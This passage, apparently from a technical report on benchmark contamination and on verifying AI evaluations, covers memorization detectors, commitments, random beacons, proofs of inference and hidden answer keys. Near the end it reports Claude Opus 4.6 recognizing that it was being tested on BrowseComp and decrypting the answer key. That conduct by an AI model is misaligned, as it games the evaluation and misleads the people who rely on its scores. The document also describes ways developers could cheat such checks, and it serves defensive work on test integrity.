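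The detection methods produced both false positives and false negatives. The researchers ran CoDeC on four collections of text and four sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training data. CoDeC flagged not only the part of each collection used for training but also the part the developers had held back. LLM Dataset Inference wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the training sections of MMLU and DROP, possibly because those sections differ from the test sections in difficulty or style. It also failed to detect the training section of a medical exam benchmark in all seven medical models that had trained on it.

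*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that memorization detectors can miss paraphrased training data, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out that later training on human feedback can erase the probability patterns these detectors rely on. If a detector finds no memorization, that is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the test.

Positive results also need careful interpretation. Suppose 20 of 100 models are contaminated, and a detector flags 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the clean ones. It will flag 12 contaminated models and eight clean ones, so 40 percent of the flagged models will be clean.

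### How much contamination raises scores

Even a correct detection doesn't show how many points the contamination added. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems that require written solutions. They mixed up to 3,162 copies of the test set into ordinary web text and trained a separate model from scratch on each mixture, with model sizes from 34 to 344 million parameters.

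Models that had seen ten copies or fewer scored about as low as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. Rewording the problems without changing the numbers, or changing the numbers without changing the wording, brought scores back to almost zero, so the gains came from memorized solutions.

It took far fewer copies of the test text to change the models' probabilities than to change their scores. After training on a single copy, nearly all the models predicted the text better than the researchers estimated an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power. A detector based on probabilities can therefore correctly flag contamination that has not raised the score.

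The effect also depends on how testers run the model. Language models often choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 40, because a single wrong token can stop the model from reproducing a memorized solution. Longer solutions were harder to reproduce, and further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

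These copy counts are hard to translate to leading models. For the largest model in the study, 100 copies made up about 2 percent of the training text. In a training run of 30 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.0005 percent. However, the study also found that larger models gain more from the same number of copies.

Training on equivalent problems can raise a model's benchmark scores even if it never sees exact copies of the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to either the items in one half or rewritten equivalents of those items, then tested it on the original items in both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over. All figures in the table below are percentages. Where they tried several kinds of equivalents, the table shows the kind that helped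 most on the practiced half.

| Benchmark and training material | Before training | Practiced half, after | Other half, after | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles told as stories), exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, equivalents | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
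| ZebraLogic, equivalents | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, both kinds of training raised scores on both halves of the benchmark by more than 20 points, while scores on the related benchmark hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning improvement that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not beyond it. The evidence that the improvement stops there is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark from the start. On MBPP, training on equivalents also raised the score on HumanEval, a different benchmark, by almost 12 points. On ZebraLogic, training on equivalents made little difference at best, and one kind of equivalent lowered the score by more than eight points.

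The researchers also tested a more realistic proportion of equivalents. They estimated that four in every 10,000 training examples are equivalents of any given MBPP item, and applied this rate to MuSR. Three base models trained on the resulting mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean versions on MuSR items that had no equivalents in the mixture. But because the rate is per item, applying it to 125 items made 5 percent of the training examples equivalents of a single benchmark, a large share. For Olmo 3, part of the difference also came from the clean version getting worse during training.

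### Fresh items as a control group

A tester can compare a model's scores on published and fresh items instead of looking for traces of particular items. PARAMETR-Bench does this with its public and private seeds. The comparison requires only the model's answers, and it directly measures memorization's effect on the score.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues presented GSM1k, a set of new human-written problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored clearly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. The same year, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models tended to do worse when the numbers changed, which could be due to memorization or to harder arithmetic.

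People who write new problems by hand can't be sure the new problems are exactly as hard as the old ones. A tester with a generator can avoid this doubt by generating 1,000 items with the same settings, publishing 500 chosen at random, and keeping the other 500 secret, so that the two sets differ only by chance.

Suppose a model later answers 82 percent of the published items and 74 percent of the secret ones correctly. The standard error of the difference is

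√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. Dividing the difference of 8 points by the unrounded standard error gives a z-score of about 3.1. If the model had no advantage on the published items, a lead this large would occur about once in 1,000 tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 13 points.

The gap between a model's scores on published and fresh items understates how much it memorized, because memorizing an item doesn't raise the score if the model could have solved it anyway. If the model always gets memorized items right and solves 74 percent of the others, a gap of 8 points means it memorized about 31 percent of the published set (0.08/0.26). Memorization is therefore hard to detect in strong models. A model that solves 97 percent of fresh items can gain at most three points, even if it memorized every published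 item.

Small tests miss contamination too. With 100 items in each set, the same 8-point gap would have a z-score of only 1.4. Generating more fresh items helps only up to a point, because the 500 published items alone contribute a standard error of 1.7 points. Testing many models creates the opposite risk of false alarms. A tester who checks 40 clean models and flags every z-score above 1.64 should expect to flag about two of them.

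Fresh items can also make probability-based detectors more reliable. When Zarzecki and colleagues ran LLM Dataset Inference with unseen texts from the same source as the suspect ones, it was right in 28 of 32 cases, with no false alarms. The false alarms on MMLU and DROP occurred when they used a benchmark's test section as the unseen set. A generator can produce as many matching unseen items as this method requires.

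### When both scores rise

As the previous section explained, this comparison can't detect training on the generator, because both scores rise. Let *a* be the score a model would get without special preparation, *g* the gain from practicing on the generator, and *m* the further gain from memorizing published items. Then

published score = *a* + *g* + *m*,
fresh score = *a* + *g*,
difference = *m*.

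Comparing the two scores does not reveal a gain from practice that raises both equally. If the developer in the example trains the model on a million other items from the generator and it then scores 93 percent on both sets, the z-score is zero. The tester then has no sign that practice raised the fresh score from 74 to 93 percent.

The MuSR results show that even exact copies can go undetected. A tester who compared the two halves after that training would see a gap of only 0.6 points and might conclude that nothing had leaked. On MBPP, copies left a gap of 14 points, probably because its problems have less in common. The comparison works best when items are varied, but many generators produce very similar items.

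CoDeC might help with this. Training on some MMLU questions raised the CoDeC score on others, so training on a generator should raise the score on fresh items from it. Senatorov and colleagues got CoDeC scores between 0 and 1.3 percent for five models on iGSM, a set of generated math problems, so a model trained on the generator might stand out. But the MMLU result involved questions written by people, and a high CoDeC score on generated items wouldn't show how much the training had raised the model's benchmark score. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. This is a simpler version of the transfer test in the previous section.

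### Do rugged scores solve the problem?

Liang and colleagues compare public benchmarks with ArxivRoll, their private test built from recent papers. If a model scores *Pᵢ* on a public benchmark and *Cᵢ* on ArxivRoll questions from the same field, its "rugged score" over *N* such pairs is

*RS* = (2/*N*) Σ (*Pᵢ* − *Cᵢ*)/(*Pᵢ* + *Cᵢ*).

The full formula adds a similar term for benchmarks without a counterpart in the same field. Equal public and private scores give 0, and a public score three times the private one gives 1. Scores of 82 and 74 percent, as in the earlier example, would give 0.10. Liang and colleagues report values between 0.48 and 1.41 for 14 models, with the Qwen and Phi families highest. They interpret these values as how much public benchmarks overestimate a model.

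Rugged scores do avoid the blind spot in one respect. A model that practices on imitations of a public benchmark should improve on that benchmark but not much on ArxivRoll, which has different kinds of questions, so the gain from practice no longer cancels out. But the different questions can also give a clean model a high rugged score, since putting shuffled sentences back in order may be harder than answering the questions in a public benchmark.

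Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, which probably adds to the gap. On the sentence-ordering questions, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, Phi-4-Reasoning scored about 2 percent and Qwen3-14B about 5 percent, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 29 percent. The two low scorers probably reached the limit before they gave an answer. For example, a model that scored 80 percent on public benchmarks and 30 percent on ArxivRoll would have a rugged score of 0.91. If the token limit cut its ArxivRoll score to 5 percent, its rugged score would rise to 1.76, even though its training had not changed.

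A second version of the score uses each model's rank instead of its accuracy. This removes the effect of a test that is equally hard for every model, but it also hides any overestimation that all the models share. Liang and colleagues also measure how much a model's private scores vary between fields, as a sign of lopsided training. Practice spread evenly across the fields wouldn't show up in that variation.

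The blind spot is worse if a developer practices on ArxivRoll's own question types. The program that writes the questions is public, and a developer could run it on plenty of old papers. If practice raised the ArxivRoll score in the example from 30 to 60 percent, the rugged score would fall from 0.91 to 0.29, and the model's public results would look more trustworthy.

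## Using commitments to fix the test and the model in advance

Comparing a model's scores on published and fresh items works only if the tester chose the fresh items fairly and the developer didn't adjust the model after seeing them. Outsiders usually have to take both on trust. Commitments let them check both, provided each side commits before anyone can know the items.

### Salted hashes

To commit to a message, which could be a seed, a program or a file of model weights, someone picks a long random string called a salt and publishes

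*c* = *H*(salt, message),

where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. To open the commitment later, they publish the salt and the message, so that anyone can check the hash.

To break the binding property and open *c* to a second message, its maker would need to find two different inputs with the same output, called a collision. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256, and the best known general method for finding one needs about 2¹²⁸ hash computations.

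The salt keeps even an easily guessed message hidden until the opening. For example, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes that language models used as graders commit to each score before being told which model wrote the answer. In a pilot with 58 questions, some graders gave the same answer a different score when the prompt named its author. A score has few possible values, but a 32-byte salt gives each one 2²⁵⁶ possible hash inputs, far too many to try.

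Collision resistance doesn't guarantee hiding. For example, a hash function could copy the last bit of its input into its output and still be collision-resistant, but it would leak that bit. Users of salted hashes therefore also assume that the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the salt. In theory, commitments need no assumptions beyond those in the earlier sections, because commitment schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do.

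### A test in seven steps

Suppose a developer wants a credible score on the formula test from the introduction. The two sides could proceed like this:

1. They publish the rules: the number of items, the difficulty settings, the grading, and which future value of a randomness beacon will set the seed.
2. The developer publishes *c_M* = *H*(salt, *M*), where *M* contains the model's weights, the software that runs it, its standing instructions and its sampling settings.
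3. The evaluator picks a random secret *k* and publishes *c_G* = *H*(salt, *G*, *k*), where *G* is the generator and its grader.
4. The beacon issues the agreed value *ρ*, and the evaluator computes the seed *r* = *H*(*k*, *ρ*, *c_M*, *c_G*).
5. The evaluator runs *G* on *r*, gives the items to the model once, and publishes the answers.
6. The evaluator opens *c_G*. The developer opens *c_M*, either to everyone or, if the weights are a trade secret, to an auditor.
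7. Anyone can check the evaluator's opening, recompute *r*, regenerate the items and grade the answers again.

Neither side can influence the seed to its advantage, because each has fixed its contribution before *ρ* exists. The secret *k* matters when the developer's own servers run the model, because without *k* a developer who had the generator could compute the whole test as soon as the beacon value was published.

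Because the seed includes *c_M*, each model gets different test items. To give several models the same items, the evaluator can wait until all the developers have committed and then hash the full list of their commitments into the seed.

The beacon must be something nobody can predict or influence. A group of organizations called the League of Entropy runs drand, a widely used beacon. Each member holds a share of a signing key. Every three seconds, enough members sign the current round's number to produce a joint signature. The hash of that signature is the random value. Each round has only one valid signature, so the members can't choose among several, and anyone can verify it with the group's public key. However, if enough members colluded, they could sign future rounds early and compute their values. A lottery draw can also serve as a beacon.

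### When steps happen out of order

Each row of the table describes two steps in the wrong order and what can then go wrong.

| Wrong order | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Beacon value before the model commitment | If the developer can compute the items, it can train on them or pick the variant that does best |
| Beacon value before the evaluator's commitment | The evaluator can try many secrets and keep one whose items suit a favored model |
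| Test before the beacon value | The evaluator chose the items itself, and the beacon proves nothing about them |
| Test before the model commitment | The developer can commit to a different model from the one that took the test |
| Test before the evaluator's commitment | The evaluator can choose a generator or grading rule to fit the answers |
| Evaluator's opening before the model commitment | The developer can practice on the exact generator before fixing its model |
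| Evaluator's opening before its commitment | The secret is public from the start, so there is nothing left to hide |
| Evaluator's opening before the beacon value | The developer can compute the items the moment the value appears |
| Evaluator's opening before the test | The developer's servers can look up the answers during the test |
| Evaluator's commitment before the model commitment | Nothing, if both precede the beacon value and the evaluator's stays closed |

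The manipulation in the second row can raise a score by several points. If a model solves 74 percent of items on average, its scores on different 500-item tests have a standard deviation of about 2 points. An evaluator with access to the model could try 1,000 secrets and expect to find a test on which the model scores about 80 percent. Every item in that test would be a genuine output of the generator, and every opening would pass verification.

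*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an audit can mislead badly when the developer knows the data before committing to a model. In the audits it studied, a developer proves that a hidden model meets some standard without revealing its weights. One model passed with over 99 percent accuracy on the audit data but scored under 30 percent on fresh data from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as designed, but the proof covered only the audit data. The paper proposes making the audit data independent of both the model and its training data. In the seven steps, the beacon value provides this independence because it comes after the model commitment. An evaluator can't reuse the items for a later model, because the developer may have seen them by then.

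Committing to the test and the model in advance prevents a developer from training on the test items, but not from training on the generator that produces them. A developer can train a model on a million formulas from the generator, commit to that model, and follow every step of the protocol honestly.

### Choosing a sample nobody could pick

The owner of a private test may want to show that its items are sound without publishing them all. If the owner picks which items to disclose, it can leave out the bad ones. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, present a protocol called NoCherry that lets a beacon choose instead:

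1. The owner hashes each item with its own salt. It signs the list of hashes together with the sampling rate and the number *a* of the current beacon round.
2. It sends this commitment to several independent servers, which record when it arrived.
3. The value from round *a* + 2, combined with a hash of the whole commitment, determines the sample.
4. The owner reveals the selected items and their salts. Anyone can check that these are the items the beacon value selects, and an item the owner fails to reveal counts as bad.

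The rule for choosing the round must give the owner enough time to register but no time to react to the draw. A server accepts a commitment only if round *a* + 2 is still more than one second away by the server's own clock. It also refuses a commitment that names a round more than a second in the future. Drand's rounds last three seconds, so if an owner signs one second into round 100, the value for round 102 appears five seconds later, and the owner has four seconds to reach every server. A server that receives the commitment too late must refuse it rather than switch to a later round.

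Karamuk and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule, under which each server uses the first round after the commitment arrives. They ran three servers and spread the arrival times over up to three seconds. In 211 of 420 trials, the servers did not all use the same round, and in 208 of those the two rounds gave different samples. An owner could have kept the sample that produced the better result. Under the fixed rule, all 807 accepted submissions used round *a* + 2.

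The protocol's detection formula gives the probability that a sample of *m* items out of *n* includes at least one of *k* bad ones:

*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*)/C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. With 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a 10 percent sample, *P* is about 0.65, so the owner escapes with probability 0.35. This is close to 0.9¹⁰, since each bad item has a 90 percent chance of staying out of the sample. With 50 bad items the chance of escape falls below half a percent, but a single bad item escapes nine times out of ten. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize a bad item when they see one.

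### Repeated draws

An owner who can draw more than one sample has a better chance of escaping detection. Changing a salt or the order of the items produces a new commitment to the same data, and the beacon value then selects a different sample. The owner can register several such commitments and show only the one with the best sample. If each is caught with probability *P*, the chance that at least one of *g* commitments escapes is 1 − *Pᵍ*. In the example, registering five commitments instead of one raises this chance from 0.35 to 0.88.

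Penalties can't easily make up for this. Suppose one item in the collection is bad, the sample is 10 percent, and the owner gains *G* if the bad item goes undetected and loses *R* if it is caught. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the owner can't expect to gain by cheating if *R* is at least 9 times *G*. With five hidden attempts, *R* would have to be 99,999 times *G*, because the owner would be caught only if all five samples contained the bad item.

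NoCherry limits repeated draws by tying each commitment to a name. Before the audit, the people who will rely on it agree with the owner on a name for the commitment and a list of required servers. Each server registers only one commitment per name, and the audit counts only if every required server signed a receipt for the same commitment. One honest server on the list is enough to stop a second draw under that name.

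An owner could still look at its sample, dislike it, and blame a server failure for the missing receipts. To prevent this, the people relying on the audit ask every required server afterwards what it registered under the agreed name. If any server holds a commitment signed by the owner, that commitment counts as the audit, which fails without a full set of receipts. A real server failure also makes the audit fail. The rule gives no protection if the people relying on the audit accept any name or signing key the owner offers, because the owner can easily create new keys. The organizers have to tie each key to an identifiable institution by other means.

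The seven-step test has the same weakness. A developer who registers 100 commitments to one model, each with a different salt, gets 100 different tests, so the evaluator has to agree in advance on one commitment per developer. Committing to a model also doesn't stop a developer from first choosing the best of many models, a problem covered in a later section.

NoCherry needs little computation. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds, and checking a server's receipt took between 0.12 and 0.24 seconds. The commitment is 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes in total. Hashing ran at 400 mebibytes per second, so a terabyte of model weights would take about 40 minutes. Reliability is a bigger problem, because a commitment has to reach every required server on time. When the software used its own clock as well as the beacon's website to work out the current round, 126 of 140 trials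 succeeded at all three servers. The failures came when the researchers spread the arrivals over 2.5 seconds or more. These were local tests, and Karamuk and colleagues haven't measured delays across the internet.

A random sample provides evidence only about the items the owner committed to. The owner could commit to 1,000 excellent questions and test models on different ones, unless the people running the test check every question against the committed list.

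### One public test, many auditors

If the generator is public, a beacon can also save auditors work. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), the parties first fix the model, the generator, the grading rules and the method of turning a future public value into seeds. Once the beacon publishes that value, everyone can produce the same items. The model's owner runs the model on all of them once, and any number of auditors can then check the claimed score by repeating a small part of that work.

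The simplest version is a spot check. Suppose an owner claims a score of 80 percent on 10,000 items and publishes a pass or fail for each, but the true score is 77 percent. At least 300 of the published results are then false. An auditor who reruns 100 randomly chosen items will find at least one false result with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Without the published results, the auditor would have to run around 2,000 items to tell 77 from 80 percent about as reliably.

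In general, catching errors of size *g* requires the owner to evaluate on the order of 1/*g*² items and each auditor to evaluate on the order of 1/*g*. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better. In another version they give, the owner sends only totals for progressively smaller groups of items, and the auditor follows a random path down to a single item and reruns it. This needs less communication than sending every result.

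The auditor must pick the items to rerun after the owner has published its results, using randomness the owner can't predict. If the auditor chose them using the same public value that generated the test, the owner would know which results to get right and could invent the rest.

Human grading makes small errors harder to catch. If the owner's graders and the auditor's graders disagree by an average of *κ*, the usable gap shrinks from *g* to *g* − 2*κ*. With pass-or-fail grading, disagreement on one item in 100 means the protocol can't reliably catch errors of 2 points or less.

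The saving also depends on having a generator. If the items have to come from real users, the auditor must collect about 1/*g*² of them itself, even with the owner's help. A score on generated items can differ from a score on real ones by as much as the two distributions differ, and by far more for small groups. If the distributions differ by 1 percent, a bound from the paper allows the error rate for a group that makes up 10 percent of the generated data to be off by as much as 22 points.

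### Sealed exams

Some abilities are hard to test with a generator, so people have to write the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), a position paper by Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, proposes supervised exams for AI models, with secret questions that the organizers keep replacing. Its prototype, PeerBench, gives more weight to validators with good reputations and makes score calculations auditable. NoCherry implements the random quality check that the PeerBench paper only sketched. Its developers plan to use it in a video benchmark whose test cases come from independent institutions. Each institution would have one invited participant, which would limit repeated attempts under new identities.

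*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes an evaluation based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Volunteers propose difficult tasks, and a committee selects some and seals them. Developers know the rules and the answer format, but not what kinds of task to expect. They freeze their models before the organizers reveal the tasks, and the organizers run every model with the same software. The organizers then publish the tasks, the code and the results. If they discover a grading error, they have to disclose it, fix it and test every model again.

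An advantage over a public generator is that developers don't know the kinds of task and have no program to practice on. But the committee chooses the tasks without a beacon, so it could favor a developer by selecting tasks that suit that developer's model or by leaking them. Cruz and Aji rely on conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this. They also acknowledge that a small set of tasks may not represent a model's abilities well. Their proposal has not yet had a trial run.

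The organizers would publish a hash of the encrypted archive to show that nobody altered the tasks after sealing. This fixes the encrypted file, but with some common encryption methods, someone can build a file that decrypts to different contents under two keys. The organizers should therefore commit to the key as well, or hash the unencrypted tasks with a salt.

### Did the committed model answer?

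A model commitment fixes a file but doesn't prove that the file produced the answers. If the questions go to the developer's servers, the developer can send them on to a larger model, a version trained for the test, or a person, and still open the commitment correctly afterwards. Cruz and Aji therefore suggest reporting models that the organizers run themselves separately from models that run on a developer's servers. They also suggest repeating a few questions to see whether a remote model changes during the exam, but a developer who used the same substitute throughout would pass this check.

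The most direct solution is for the evaluator to receive the weights, check them against the commitment and run the model. Many developers refuse to hand over their weights, but they can provide a proof of inference, a cryptographic proof that a particular output came from running the committed weights on a particular input. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

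*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes how this can work for a transformer, the standard design for language models, which processes text in a series of layers. The provider publishes a commitment to all the weights. For each question, it produces a proof for each layer that the layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. Hashes link each layer's output to the next layer's input, so the provider can't insert numbers from another model halfway through. The auditor checks every proof and every link.

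Even with a proof of inference, a developer could generate 50 answers to a question and submit the best one with a valid proof, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. To prevent this, the evaluator can derive the model's random choices from the test's seed and require the proof to cover them. The proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) states that a full proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Wang projects that a proof for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster system, which proved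 about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent open model. Verification took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. With the work split across machines, the system reached 1,855 tokens per minute.

At 86 tokens per minute, proving every answer on a test with 1,000 items and 10,000 tokens per answer would take about 81 days. The developer can instead publish all 1,000 answers and then prove only 50 of them, selected by a new beacon value, which would cut the proving time to about four days. If another model wrote 100 of the answers, the sample would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

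Proving may soon take much less computing time. In August 2026, the startup Attestable announced that it could prove 53 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics processor for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 31B. At that speed, proving the whole test would take a little over two days. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the company hasn't named its proof system or published a security analysis, so outsiders can't judge how hard it would be to make a false proof. The system also rounds some of the model's calculations to 8-bit integers. The developer would have to commit to that rounded version and use it in the test, and its score might differ slightly from that of the model customers use.

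Proofs can be produced faster if they give a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues propose a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation, and the auditor checks the arithmetic at each step along a random path from the output back to the input. This cuts the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the method detected substitutes that behaved very differently from the promised model. That would help against a developer who uses a much stronger model, but a lightly modified copy of the committed model may be harder to detect. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values.

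*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides a few extra tokens in an encrypted prompt. The user already knows what the right model outputs for these tokens, and the provider can't tell which ones they are. In the paper's experiments, even a copy of the model with one extra training step gave clearly different outputs. One version of the method ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on Llama 2 7B. However, a provider can cheat by running the right model on only part of the prompt and hoping that part includes all the hidden tokens. The method also assumes that the weights are public, so it doesn't yet suit a developer who wants to keep them secret.

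## Keeping questions and answers secret

Commitments hide a test only until the tester opens them, and opened items can end up in the next model's training data. A tester who wants to reuse the same questions, or let other people run the test, has to keep part of the test secret for longer. Keeping the whole test private is the simplest option, but as Truong and colleagues point out, outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it. The table compares five ways of hiding part of a test while people are still using it.

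| Method | What stays secret | From whom | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | The answers, and sometimes the questions | Anyone without the key | Whoever holds the key |
| Hashed answers | Answers that are hard to guess | Everyone except the experts who wrote them | The experts to be right, and developers to report their scores honestly |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of answers | The answers a model finds | Everyone except the model's provider | The provider, to have used its model |
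| Confidential hardware | The questions and the model's weights | The developer can't see the questions, and the tester can't see the weights | The chip maker, the cloud company and the authors of the software inside |
| Release in a model's internal representation | The wording of the questions | Everyone except the test's authors | The authors, because nobody else can read the questions |

### An encrypted file with a public key

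Some benchmark authors publish their answers in an encrypted file and put the key in the benchmark's public code. A web crawler that copies the file gets only scrambled characters, but anyone running the test can decrypt it. This is a sensible precaution against accidental contamination, but it is not meant to stop someone who looks for the answers.

In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had decrypted test answers while being evaluated on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model identified two of the questions as possible test questions, partly because they were unusually specific. It then worked out which test they came from and used the public key to recover the answers. It confirmed one answer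 with an ordinary web search and submitted the other directly.

The model tried the same thing on 16 other questions and failed because of technical obstacles, such as pages that required a login. On four questions, the model stopped looking for the answer, looked for the benchmark instead, and never gave a usable response. Anthropic didn't consider the behavior a security problem because it hadn't told the model to avoid such searches.

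The episode barely affected the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an improved check found 11 "unintended solutions" in the version of the test where several copies of the model work together. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those 11 questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. In the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three such solutions wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a similar correction of nine solutions, which lowered that model's single-agent score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. Since The Decoder counts only two successful decryptions, most of the flagged solutions for Opus 4.6 probably came from answers leaked elsewhere online.

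A stronger cipher would have made no difference here, because the key was available to anyone who looked for it. The tester could instead keep the key on a grading server that receives answers and returns a score, but users would then have to trust the server's operator. The model needs internet access in a test of web browsing, so Anthropic blocks a list of pages, which has to cover every copy of the file, and checks the records of each run afterwards. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic has another model look for signs that an answer came from a page about the test. Staff review the flagged cases and mark the confirmed ones wrong.

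### Hashing the answers

A hash has no decryption key to leave lying around. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing hashed answers for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as bioterrorism, because an ordinary answer key on that subject would itself be a danger. The questions remain readable. To score a model, anyone can hash its answers and see which ones match. Experts and an auditor create the test together:

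1. Each expert writes questions with answers and hashes every answer together with its question.
2. The experts send the auditor the questions and the hashes, but not the answers.
3. The auditor passes each question to the other experts. Those who know the answer return its hash.
4. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree, and publishes the rest.

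The auditor can therefore check that experts agree without learning their answer. But changing one character of an answer produces a completely different hash, so each question needs one narrow answer with a standard spelling. Essay questions won't work, nor will questions whose answers can be phrased in two acceptable ways.

Short answers are a more serious problem because attackers can guess them. In the commitments described earlier, a secret salt prevents this. In a hashmark, the question serves as the salt, and everyone can read it. This stops an attacker from hashing a long list of common answers once and reusing the results for every question, but the attacker can still test guesses on a single question. Adding a secret salt would stop outsiders from grading their own models, since anyone able to check an answer can use the same method to test guesses.

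Bricman's remedy is slow hashing, which websites use to protect passwords. The Argon2id function can be set to need so much time and memory that one processor core computes only about one hash per minute. The table compares the longest time needed to find an answer by guessing when the hash is fast, at a billion guesses per second, and when it uses Bricman's settings on one core.

| Possible answers | Guesses needed at most | Fast hash | Slow hash |
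|---|---|---|---|
| Four multiple-choice options | 4 | Instant | 4 minutes |
| The 100 likeliest answers according to a model | 100 | Instant | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| A list of 100,000 known names | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 69 days |
| Any ten-digit number | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds | 19,000 years |

Slow hashing helps protect the ten-digit number. An attacker with 10,000 cores would need almost two years to try every possibility, while an honest evaluator with 1,000 answers to check needs about 17 hours on one core. But slow hashing is useless for multiple-choice questions at any tolerable speed.

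The second row is the most worrying for AI evaluation. A model that usually gets a question wrong on its first attempt may still have the right answer among its first 100. Checking 100 guesses for each of 1,000 questions takes at most 69 days on one core, or less than two hours on 1,000 cores. The developer could then train on the answers. Better models also make better guesses, so a published hashmark becomes easier to crack over time.

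Bricman acknowledges this attack and replies that a model needing only a few guesses already has some of the knowledge. That is a reasonable defense if the aim is to avoid teaching people anything dangerous. But it doesn't make the score reliable, because outsiders can't tell an answer given on the first attempt from one found on the ninetieth. Revealing only the total number of right answers doesn't help either, because someone can change one answer and see whether the total drops.

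Developers can also lie about their results, and on dangerous topics they may want to report a low score. The questions are also readable, so they can draw attention to dangerous ideas. Bricman suggests mixing in harmless questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90 percent while missing every question that matters.

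### Publishing answers that are partly random

*CapBencher*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, lets a tester publish an answer key without fully revealing the true answers. The tester rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers, then picks one at random for the key.

For example, a question might ask for 12 × 9 and then tell the model to choose either 0 or 1 and add it to the result. Both 108 and 109 are correct, and the tester flips a coin to decide which to publish in the answer key. Even a model that multiplies perfectly will match the key only half the time, so no model should score much above 50 percent unless it has memorized the key, in which case it can score 100 percent.

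On a test with 1,000 such questions, a model that can solve every question and has memorized none of the key would average 500 matches, with a standard deviation of about 16. If it had memorized a tenth of the key, it would average 550, a score it would reach less than once in 1,000 tests without memorization. CapBencher works best on strong models, so it complements the comparison of published and fresh items, which is less effective for them because their scores have little room to improve. A model that can solve only 60 percent of the questions would average 30 percent without memorization, and would have to memorize about 29 percent of the key to raise its expected score to the 50 percent ceiling.

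The published key only partly hides the true answers, since a published 109 reveals that the product is 108 or 109. A developer who deliberately trains on the key can also avoid detection by having the model get enough questions wrong to score just below 50 percent. The method also makes models harder to compare. Two models that solve 80 and 74 percent of the questions would score about 40 and 37 percent, and the tester would need roughly five times as many questions to tell them apart as reliably as with the true answers.

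### Proving an answer without revealing it

Formulas with planted solutions don't need an answer key, but if a developer publishes a correct assignment to prove that its model succeeded, the next model can be trained on it. *P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) avoids this with zero-knowledge proofs. The problems are public, and each developer proves that it has correct answers without revealing them.

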